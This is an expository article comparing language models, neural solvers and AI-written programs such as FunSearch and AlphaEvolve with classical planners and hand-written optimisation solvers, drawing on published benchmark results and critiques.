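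A language model can avoid the trap by having the worker pick up every spanner he passes. Childsnack has a similarly simple solution, which is to make each child a suitable sandwich and take it to the right table. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well in domains like these, where the plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because running a lift is repetitive too, and Gemini solved 36 of the Miconic tasks while all three planners solved 45. Miconic plans are much longer, with up to 470 passengers and more than 1,400 actions. If a model gets each action wrong with probability p, a plan of n actions is entirely correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At one mistake in a thousand, that is about 90% for 100 actions and 37% for 1,000. A classical planner updates the state without error after every action, so length alone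 doesn't cause mistakes.

Plans in Rovers are long and have to keep track of up to 29 vehicles as they collect samples, take photographs and send back the results. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so a program that can search thousands of alternatives has an obvious advantage.

The classical planners use the same search in every domain, whereas a language model can choose a different strategy for each. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This always works and needs no search, though it may take more moves than necessary. A programmer who knew that the task was Blocksworld could write the same strategy in a few lines of code, and the program would solve all 45 tasks almost instantly. Gemini would do no better than that program, but it has an advantage over a general-purpose planner because it found the strategy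 without anyone writing it for Blocksworld.

### What happens when the names are scrambled

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings. The planners' scores don't change, but every language model that had solved any tasks now solved fewer:

| Model | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
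| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The models evidently use the meanings of words. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its score and DeepSeek-R1 about 40%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu, which is very hard to explain if Gemini only matches familiar words. Gemini needed more computation to do this, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text).

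Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, even with the names scrambled. It could then have drawn on strategies from its training data. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it lost only seven tasks across those four, the same number as across the four it recognised. Recognising a domain by name therefore seems to explain little of its score. The individual tasks were new, but all eight domains had been public since at least 2023, so Gemini may still have learned how to solve even the ones it didn't name.

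### Cost and checking

The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and often needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved fewer tasks than any of them, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solve as many tasks. For a company that plans thousands of deliveries a day in a well-described domain, that difference alone could be enough reason to choose a classical planner.

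The limits on the planners and the language models are also hard to compare. The planners had 30 minutes, while the language models had one attempt of whatever length the provider allowed. More time would probably have helped the planners only a little, because the number of states grows so fast with task size. More attempts might have helped the language models more, because a validator can pick out any plan that works.

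The validator VAL goes through a plan one action at a time from the initial state. It confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies the effects, and then checks that the final state meets the goal. This takes little time even for a plan of a thousand actions. A language model combined with a validator is sound as long as the user discards every plan that fails.

Language models are still not complete planners, so when a model's plan fails, the user doesn't know whether a valid plan exists. Goebel and Zips found that o1 sometimes declared a task unsolvable, although Fast Downward solved all but two of the 93 tasks. The classical planner LAMA left 156 of the 360 newer tasks unsolved, so completeness means less in practice than in theory. But unlike a language model's failure, a classical planner's failure proves that no plan exists if the planner has explored every reachable state.

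A validator also checks a plan only against the PDDL description, which may itself be wrong. Pereira and colleagues found a mistake in one of the 2023 competition's practice tasks, where a floor tile was listed as clear although a robot was standing on it. A validator would have accepted a plan that moved a second robot onto the same tile.

### Failures on simple puzzles

Language models have done much worse in some other tests. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120B on very simple Sokoban levels, each a straight corridor with one box to push to a target at the far end. The models became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. They often miscounted the squares, and in long corridors they tended to repeat the same step until they ran out of tokens.

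This is hard to reconcile with the valid plans of several hundred actions that Corrêa and colleagues report. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, which probably explains part of the difference. The format may matter even more. Monti and colleagues drew each corridor as a row or column of identical characters, which the model had to count, whereas every square in a PDDL task has its own name. When GPT-5-mini wrote the PDDL task and passed it to a classical planner, it improved only modestly. The planner nearly always found a solution, but often to a corridor of the wrong length. These results measure how well the model reads a drawing more than how well it plans, though a real user may well have a drawing rather than a PDDL file.

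In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues looked for separate skills within planning. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight types, then used a statistical method from educational testing to infer which types draw on the same ability. Two abilities explained most of the results. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, were better at judging whether a single action is possible and what it changes, but hardly better at judging what can still be reached from a given state or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan.

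A classical planner gets this second kind of information from its search and its landmarks. Difficulty with this information would fit the language models' low scores in Sokoban, but Huang and colleagues tested far smaller models than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may not share the weakness. Many researchers still prefer to use language models as assistants to a planner. In *Inspire or Predict?*, for example, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) have a model propose intermediate states that break a large task into smaller ones, then use Fast Downward to search between them.

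### Finding the shortest plan

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether one of Google's own models finds short plans as well as valid ones. They gave Gemini 3 Pro four series of increasingly large Blocksworld tasks, in which it had to dig particular blocks out of towers and stack them. LAMA had 60 seconds per task:

| Series | Tasks | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest plans from Gemini 3 Pro |
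|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Towers, heights and goal blocks all increase | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Two goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's plans were often as short as possible, even on tasks that LAMA couldn't solve. With 24 goal blocks in separate towers, LAMA used 284 actions and Gemini used 188, the minimum. But Gemini failed on more than half of the tasks in every series, and LAMA had only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues.

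The tasks also suited a simple strategy. When each goal block is in its own tower and the lowest one is already on the table, the length of the shortest plan is

2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

because each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each goal block except the lowest takes two actions to stack. Anyone who follows this procedure gets a shortest plan without searching. With two goal blocks in each tower, it is sometimes better to move a goal block straight to its final place while clearing the tower. Gemini mostly missed this, and its valid plans in that series were typically 25 to 35% too long. It seems to have found a good procedure for the simpler tasks and kept using it where it was no longer the best.

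Gemini also can't guarantee that its plans are the shortest possible. Bohnet and colleagues could tell which plans were shortest because they had worked out the minimum length in advance, which is possible only for specially built tasks. Corrêa and colleagues accept that classical planners still have a decisive lead in optimal planning.

Optimal planning is much harder for classical planners too. With five minutes per task, Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221 of the 900 competition tasks that Pereira and colleagues used. Their system solved 281 by running A* with heuristics that GPT-5.6 Sol had written and proved admissible. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any model in the 360-task comparison, but it wrote only the heuristics, and a classical search found the plans.

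## Where do hand-written solvers still win?

Combinatorial optimisation means choosing the best of a finite but enormous number of arrangements, such as delivery routes, factory schedules or warehouse sites. Learned systems have mostly failed to match the field's specialised solvers. Programmers have spent decades building knowledge of particular problems into these solvers, so they are much harder to match than classical planners, which have to work in any domain.

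### How LKH improves a tour

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of cities. People can still find tours very close to the shortest for maps with millions of cities.

One of the best programs for the travelling salesman problem is LKH, the Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun solver. Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published its central idea in 1973, and the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun has developed the solver since the late 1990s. LKH starts with a complete tour, removes some of its roads, and reconnects the pieces with shorter roads.

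In an invented example, cities A, B, C and D are the corners of a rectangle, in order. A and B are 24 km apart, and B and C are 14 km apart. A fifth city, P, lies inside the rectangle, 13 km from both A and B and 15 km from both C and D. The current tour, A–B–C–P–D–A, is 82 km long. Visiting P between A and B instead would shorten the tour, but no exchange of just two roads would, so a program that tried only such exchanges would stop here.

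LKH can chain several exchanges together:

| Step | Total removed minus total added | Effect of returning to A now |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A–B (24 km) | 24 km | |
| Add B–P (13 km) | 11 km | |
| Remove P–C (15 km) | 26 km | Adding C–A (27.8 km) makes the tour 1.8 km longer |
| Add C–D (24 km) | 2 km | |
| Remove D–P (15 km) | 17 km | Adding P–A (13 km) makes the tour 4 km shorter |

After the third step, the only available tour is longer than the original. LKH continues anyway because it only requires the running total to stay positive after every addition. The resulting tour, A–P–B–C–D–A, is 78 km long, the shortest possible.

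Helsgaun's version tries swapping up to five roads in a single step. To limit the computation, it normally tries only about five new roads from each city, chosen by calculating which roads are likely to be in the best tour. LKH-3, from 2017, also handles restrictions such as the capacity of a delivery van.

### How neural solvers build or repair a tour

*On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) divides learned routing methods into two groups. Constructive solvers build a tour from scratch, usually with a policy that picks one city at a time. Some instead estimate how likely each road is to belong to the best tour, then use a simple rule to assemble a tour from the most likely roads. Improvement solvers start from a complete tour, as LKH does, but use a network to help choose which roads to exchange.

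Developers train these networks either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of solutions from a hand-written solver. They usually report the optimality gap, the percentage by which a tour exceeds the shortest one:

gap = 100% × (length found − shortest length) ÷ shortest length

The 82 km tour in the example has a gap of about 5.1%.

### Eight problems, one hour each

Neural solvers often find routes close to the best known on random maps with a hundred or a thousand cities. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected harder tests for *FrontierCO* from competitions and public libraries, including a map with 10 million cities. They compared 16 learned solvers on eight kinds of problem with the best hand-written solver they could find for each. Every solver had one processor core and an hour per test, and the neural solvers also had a graphics processor.

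Three of the learned solvers were language-model agents. Each used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to write a program, test it on practice problems and revise it over 64 rounds. The best program then ran on the real tests, so the solver being tested was a fixed algorithm that a language model had written.

The table gives the average gaps on the harder half of the tests. Feng and colleagues used a version of the gap that cannot exceed 100%, and they counted a failure to find any valid solution as 100%:

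| Problem | Hand-written solver | Best neural solver | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Maximum independent set | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Minimum dominating set | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| Facility location | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| Facility location with a fixed number of sites | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
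| Job-shop scheduling | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Steiner tree (cheapest connecting network) | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

The hand-written solvers won on seven of the eight problems. They lost only on vehicle routing, by about a fifth of a percentage point over ten tests, which is too little to establish a difference. An agent also narrowly won on the easier independent-set tests. The agent that won on vehicle routing had a gap of 36% on the travelling salesman problem, although both are routing problems. Feng and colleagues suspect that the model could combine known techniques but couldn't tell beforehand which combinations would work. They found no new kind of algorithm in its programs. A stronger model than o4-mini might well do better.

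Some of the hand-written solvers' tiny gaps may understate their distance from the true optimum. For facility location and dominating sets, the reference solutions came from a two-hour run of Gurobi, the same commercial solver being tested, so its gap there measures only how much a second hour helped. The learned solvers' solutions were still worse than Gurobi's.

The networks helped, but not enough to match the hand-written solver LKH-3. On the easier travelling salesman tests, a simple hand-written method that exchanges two roads at a time had a gap of 20.09%. DIFUSCO, which adds to that method a network's estimates of which roads the best route is likely to use, reduced the gap to 4.19%. LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03%.

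Neural solvers might still be useful for a quick answer, and people often recommend them for this. Feng and colleagues therefore ran LKH-3 and three neural solvers in fast settings on eleven maps. These are four of them:

| Cities | LKH-3 | LEHD | DIFUSCO | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 0.70%, 0.2 s | 17.02%, 6 s | 4.25%, 3 s | 0.82%, 27 s |
| 4,461 | 0.76%, 1 s | 16.00%, 81 s | 3.50%, 34 s | 2.64%, 39 s |
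| 13,509 | 1.53%, 4 s | 41.75%, 1,765 s | 33.14%, 164 s | 11.33%, 42 s |
| 18,512 | 1.22%, 5 s | 29.64%, 4,767 s | 30.67%, 266 s | 5.56%, 41 s |

LKH-3 took only about five seconds longer on the largest map than on the smallest, and its gap was at most 2.25% on all eleven maps. LEHD, which chooses one city at a time, took well over an hour on the largest map. SIL's running time grew much more slowly than LEHD's, but SIL was still slower than LKH-3 on every map and had a larger gap.

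### When the tests resemble the training data

LEHD's developers had reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard set of random maps. In FrontierCO, its average gap was 10% on the easier maps and 77% on the harder ones, where it sometimes found no tour. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to LEHD's training on random maps of a fixed size, since the test maps varied in both size and layout. LKH-3 isn't trained on data, so it doesn't have this mismatch.

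Thyssens and colleagues trained and tested neural solvers on problems of 100 locations, all drawn from the same fixed set of up to 10,000. A delivery company faces similar problems when it serves different combinations of the same customers. With 50 seconds per problem, the neural solvers came within 1% of the hand-written solver LKH-3 on all seven travelling salesman test sets, but did not beat it.

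In vehicle routing, where several vans of limited capacity share the customers, HGS, the leading hand-written solver, beat a learned solver by at least 1.2% on six of seven test sets. On the seventh, the learned solver's routes were 4.2% shorter than those of HGS. That result needs an independent check, because LKH-3, a very different solver from HGS, came within about 0.2% of it on the same problems. It would be surprising if both had missed routes 4% shorter with only 100 customers.

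Chin and Schiffer (2026) also reuse a fixed service area in *Neural Cluster First, Route Second*. Their network learns the geography once, then divides each day's customers among the vans, and a separate solver plans each van's route. After training on problems with 100 customers, the system produced routes for 1,000 customers that were 3.77% longer than HGS's. Most networks have a much larger gap on larger problems. Much of the improvement is probably due to the hybrid design, which comes from a hand-written method from 1981.

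### The dispute over graph networks

Unfamiliar test data can't explain every loss by a learned solver. In 2022 three researchers at Amazon reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers". They tested it on two problems, including maximum independent set, where the goal is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two directly connected. They fitted the neural network to each problem instance separately, so there was no earlier training data for the test data to differ from.

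Their comparison for this problem used one rather slow hand-written algorithm. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) tried one of the simplest alternatives, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the point with the fewest connections and deletes it and its neighbours from the network. Where every point had five connections, the greedy algorithm found sets 6% larger than the graph network's. On a problem with a million points, it was over 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that nobody should take a new method seriously until it beats this one.

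The Amazon researchers, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), responded in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*. They argued that greedy algorithms naturally do well on sparse networks, where each point has few connections, and that their own method was meant for many kinds of problem. After they switched to a different type of graph network and increased the penalty for choosing connected points, their method matched the greedy algorithm at three connections per point and came close at five. They also found that most of the earlier slowness came from an inefficient check of the finished answer.

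The greedy algorithm is a weak baseline, though. At three connections per point, both methods reached about 95% of a theoretical upper limit. Simulated annealing, a hand-written method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts some that worsen the solution early on, reaches 98.4%.

Schuetz and colleagues also reported that their running time grew in proportion to n^0.8, where n is the number of points, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. This sounds like an eventual win for the network, but the starting times matter too. If the improved network were still 100 times slower at a million points, it would catch up only on problems about 500,000 times larger, since

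(500,000)^(1.15 − 0.8) ≈ 100

Their claim about dense networks was more promising, and they repeated it in a second reply (2023), to a similar critique by Stefan Boettcher. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) later tested a range of newer AI methods on both sparse and dense networks. Wu and colleagues did not include the Amazon method, but they generally trained the learned solvers on 4,000 networks of the same kind as the tests. They compared them with the greedy algorithm and with KaMIS, the leading hand-written solver. For networks of 1,000 points, the average sizes of the sets found were:

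| Average connections per point | KaMIS | LwD (learned) | DIFUSCO (learned) | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 303.9 | 303.3 |
| 100 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 60.6 |

The learned solvers fared worse on denser graphs, the opposite of what the Amazon researchers had hoped. Wu and colleagues also looked at the order in which solvers chose points, and found that one learned solver, LTFT, chose much as the greedy algorithm does. Neither can take back a choice, whereas KaMIS can drop a point to make room for several others.

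Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had complained that the field lacked tests on hard problems, and have since built some with a larger group. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that classical algorithms still outperform graph neural networks on these tests.

A different reply comes from *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (Min and Gomes, 2026), which questions what a comparison with greedy algorithms can prove. Greedy algorithms do best where good local choices add up to a good solution, so losing to one there doesn't mean a network has learned nothing. Min and Gomes chose the travelling salesman problem, where the last few roads can be very long if the earlier choices ignored them. Their network outputs a complete tour in one pass, without any search, and they trained it only to make tours shorter.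 They compared it with the nearest-city rule, the same rule that sent the delivery van to the closest address:

| Cities | Network's gap | Nearest-city rule's gap | Time for Concorde to find the shortest tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.55% | 24.77% | 0.21 s |
| 200 | 9.18% | 25.87% | 1.18 s |
| 500 | 13.30% | 26.05% | 14.25 s |

The network has evidently learned something about whole tours that the nearest-city rule doesn't take into account. It also takes 6 milliseconds or less per tour when a powerful graphics processor handles 512 maps at once. But its gap grows quickly with the number of cities, and Concorde, a hand-written exact solver, finds the shortest tour in seconds. Min and Gomes did not test LKH, but in FrontierCO's fast test, LKH-3 took 0.2 seconds to bring the gap within 0.7% on a map with twice as many cities as their largest. The network would suit only a user who needs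 a huge number of tours and cares little about their length.

### Why these problems favour hand-written solvers

People sometimes explain such results with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible objective functions, provided that there are finitely many candidates, no algorithm tries the same candidate twice, and we measure performance only by the scores found after a given number of tries.

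For example, suppose there are three possible tours, each either short or long, which gives eight possible objective functions. Whichever tour an algorithm tries first is short in four of the eight. After two tries, the algorithm has found a short tour in six, whatever order it used.

The no free lunch theorem implies that a solver can beat blind guessing only by using some structure in its problems. People can write that structure into a program, or a network can learn it. The theorem does not imply that every solver must be equally good at the travelling salesman problem, or that learned and hand-written solvers must each win somewhere useful. It averages performance over all possible objective functions, and nearly all of these scatter scores at random over the candidates, so nobody needs to optimise them. It also assumes that an algorithm can use only the scores of the candidates it has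 tried, whereas LKH, a hand-written solver, can use every distance on the map.

People have found a lot of useful structure in the travelling salesman problem. Two tours that differ by only two roads share all the others, so they usually have similar lengths, and a program can reach a very good tour through many small improvements. The hand-written solver LKH relies on this both when it exchanges roads and when it limits its search to short lists of promising ones. A neural network has to learn such patterns from examples, and mainly has an advantage when the problems share something the solver's programmers didn't know about, such as one city's recurring customers.

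Checking a change to a tour is also quick and exact. In the five-city example, LKH needed six distances to calculate the saving, and it would need the same six if the tour had a million other cities. It can therefore test enormous numbers of changes without misjudging any. Chess programs have no quick way to find a position's true value, which is why AlphaZero's learned estimates were so useful. Learned estimates are less useful for judging a change to a tour, because the solver can already calculate the exact saving quickly.

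Hand-written solvers have a bigger advantage on large problems. LEHD would have to run its neural network 10 million times to build one tour of FrontierCO's largest map, and other neural networks ran out of memory on large problems. Within their limits, Wu and colleagues couldn't train most of their learned solvers on graphs of more than 3,000 points, while the hand-written solver KaMIS handled a million points on one processor thread. Learned solvers can be trained on small problems instead, but large problems then differ from their training data.

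### Chip placement

Chip design is harder for hand-written solvers because nobody can check a design quickly. Engineers position large blocks, mostly memory, among millions of small components. They learn the chip's real speed and power use only after other software has placed the small components and routed the wires, which can take many hours. Placement programs therefore optimise a rough substitute for speed and power use, a weighted sum of wire length, congestion and density.

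In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a network trained by reinforcement learning could place a chip's blocks in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power use, performance and area. Google used the method for its TPU chips.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's published code for laying out chips in 2023. Simulated annealing usually scored better on the rough objective that the code optimizes, and a commercial tool usually produced better finished layouts. The team also found that the rough objective was a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. Google's code started from information that a commercial tool had produced, and its results got worse without that information.

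In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that Cheng and colleagues had not tested Google's method. They said that Google's network was trained on earlier chip designs before it was used on a new one, and that Cheng and colleagues had skipped this step. By their account, Cheng's team also used a twentieth as many machines to generate training data and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. The Google researchers also said that removing the commercial tool's information had not hurt their own results.

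The missing practice is a serious objection, because learning from earlier designs was the main reason to expect the network to win. But if the network depends on that practice, a company without Google's stock of designs and computers may get little from the method, whereas simulated annealing needs no earlier designs. Google has used the method for several generations of TPU, so its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but this doesn't show whether a hand-written program with the same computing power would have done as well. Outsiders can't repeat the original comparison because Google's chip designs are secret.

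## Can AI write better algorithms than people?

A neural route solver has to run its network every time it plans a tour, which makes it slow on large maps. An AI system can instead choose its method once, by writing a program that then runs like any other fixed algorithm. People can read the program, test it and run it on an ordinary processor. The language-model agents in FrontierCO wrote programs this way, but mostly did worse than hand-written solvers. On some other problems, similar systems have written programs that beat the best human-written ones.

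### The FunSearch loop

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, pairs a language model that writes code with a program that scores it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. People write an evaluator that scores any candidate program. They usually also write a skeleton for the routine parts of the problem, and a simple first version of the function that FunSearch will improve.
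2. FunSearch picks two stored programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to the language model in order of score. The model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version on practice problems. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. FunSearch stores the new version with its score and returns to step 2.

FunSearch never changes its language model, so all the improvement accumulates in the stored programs. Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, using a list of permitted changes that people had to design for each problem. A language model trained on a great deal of code makes more sensible changes. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. Every four hours it empties the worse half of them and restarts each with the best program from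 a surviving population.

### A rule for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each one into a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The two usual rules are first fit, which takes the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which takes the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit.

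In one set of tests, each bin holds 150 units and each item takes up between 20 and 100. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) show in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that FunSearch's best rule for these tests is nearly equivalent to a much simpler one. If the item would leave no more than about 7 units free in some bin, the simpler rule puts it in the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free after adding it.

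Suppose bin A has 60 units free, bin B has 90, and items of 50, 60 and 40 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Bin A, leaving 10 | Bin B, leaving 40 |
| 60 | Bin B, leaving 30 | Bin A, leaving 0 |
| 40 | A new bin | Bin B, leaving 0 |

Best fit leaves a gap of 10 units in bin A, which no later item can fill because the smallest takes up 20. FunSearch's rule avoids such gaps and uses one fewer bin.

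Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. They evolved a separate rule for item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems:

| Test | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sizes, smallest set | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform sizes, largest set | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
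| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull sizes, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

These gains are large, but FunSearch's rules are specialized, while best fit is a general rule. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five rules written by language models and five written by people on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall and was beaten on only two collections. One of FunSearch's rules for uniform sizes came second, but FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every collection.

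Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a specialist rule by hand, with two adjustable thresholds, one for what counts as a tight fit and one for how much space to leave otherwise. With the best settings for each distribution, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the uniform sizes and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull sizes. Finding those settings took minutes on a laptop, whereas Sim and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch run. Herrmann and Pallez also found no earlier research on these particular distributions, so FunSearch had beaten general rules on a problem that apparently nobody had tried to solve.

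But the two researchers had FunSearch's rules to study, and they concede that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped. On this problem, FunSearch seems to have helped by showing that an improvement was possible, and people then found a simpler way to get it.

FunSearch's programs were also harder to understand than their length suggests. The Weibull rule is a few lines long, but one line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run the rule thousands of times and watch which bins it chose to explain what it did, much as they would have studied a neural network. They found that when the rule opens a new bin depends largely on a threshold of about 20 units, which does not appear in the code.

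Reading the code helped much more in pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a program that produced one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. On a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of FunSearch's programs treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry, and FunSearch then found much larger ones. The best lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years.

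### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs some extra additions. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices can be split the same way, and the small saving compounds with each level of splitting.

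DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022, is a version of AlphaZero that treats the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. Each move adds one multiplication, and the program tries to finish the calculation in as few moves as possible. It found a method for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and not for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor also cut the record for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method with 95.

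AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, is a more general system. It can change whole files of code, where FunSearch changed one short function, and it uses stronger language models, so it needs thousands of samples instead of about a million. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, gave it a standard numerical search program for matrix methods and had it improve the search. After 15 changes, which included a new loss function and random noise to help the search escape poor solutions, the program found a method for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. These are some of the results, with the previous records:

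| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved 14 records in all. The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six rounds of splitting into 4×4 blocks, and (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88, so the saving reaches about 12%. This counts only multiplications, and the extra additions can cancel the gain on a real computer.

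People already knew how to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications. Those methods assume that a × b equals b × a, which is false when a and b are themselves matrices, so they can't be used on larger matrices split into blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention them in a footnote, but the headline claim of the first improvement in 56 years is true only if those methods are excluded.

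The 48-multiplication method also had a practical drawback. It uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one with only rational coefficients, so real matrices no longer require complex arithmetic. It did the same for the 3×4 by 4×7 method. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with better numerical accuracy.

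### Sorting short lists

Standard sorting programs break a long list into short pieces and sort those with small, carefully optimised routines. AlphaDev, another DeepMind system based on AlphaZero, built such routines one processor instruction at a time. Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 how its routines compared with the best that people had written:

| Items to sort | Instructions, human routine | Instructions, AlphaDev |
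|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

For three items A, B and C, the human-written routine calculates the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's routine calculates only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C.

The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added AlphaDev's routines to their C++ library. According to DeepMind, this made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Cassio Neri soon wrote a routine for three items by hand that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's, and presented it in a 2023 note called *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

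### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Google's data centres face a version of bin packing in which every job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, the idle processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and evolved a short replacement. Let c be the job's share of the machine's free processor capacity and m its share of the free memory. The machine's score is

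score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score.

In an invented example, a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and its score is −3. Machine B has 10 cores and 10 GB free, so c is 0.2, m is 0.8 and its score is −5.25. The job goes to machine A, which still has 2 cores and 8 GB for another job like it. Machine B would have had 8 cores but only 2 GB left. Machine A scores higher because the sum of the formula's last two terms is lowest when c and m are equal.

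Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources compared with the previous rule. They tested it in a simulator on workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and measurements after it went into use matched the simulator's results. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because it depends on Google's workloads. Google also considered a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, but chose AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict.

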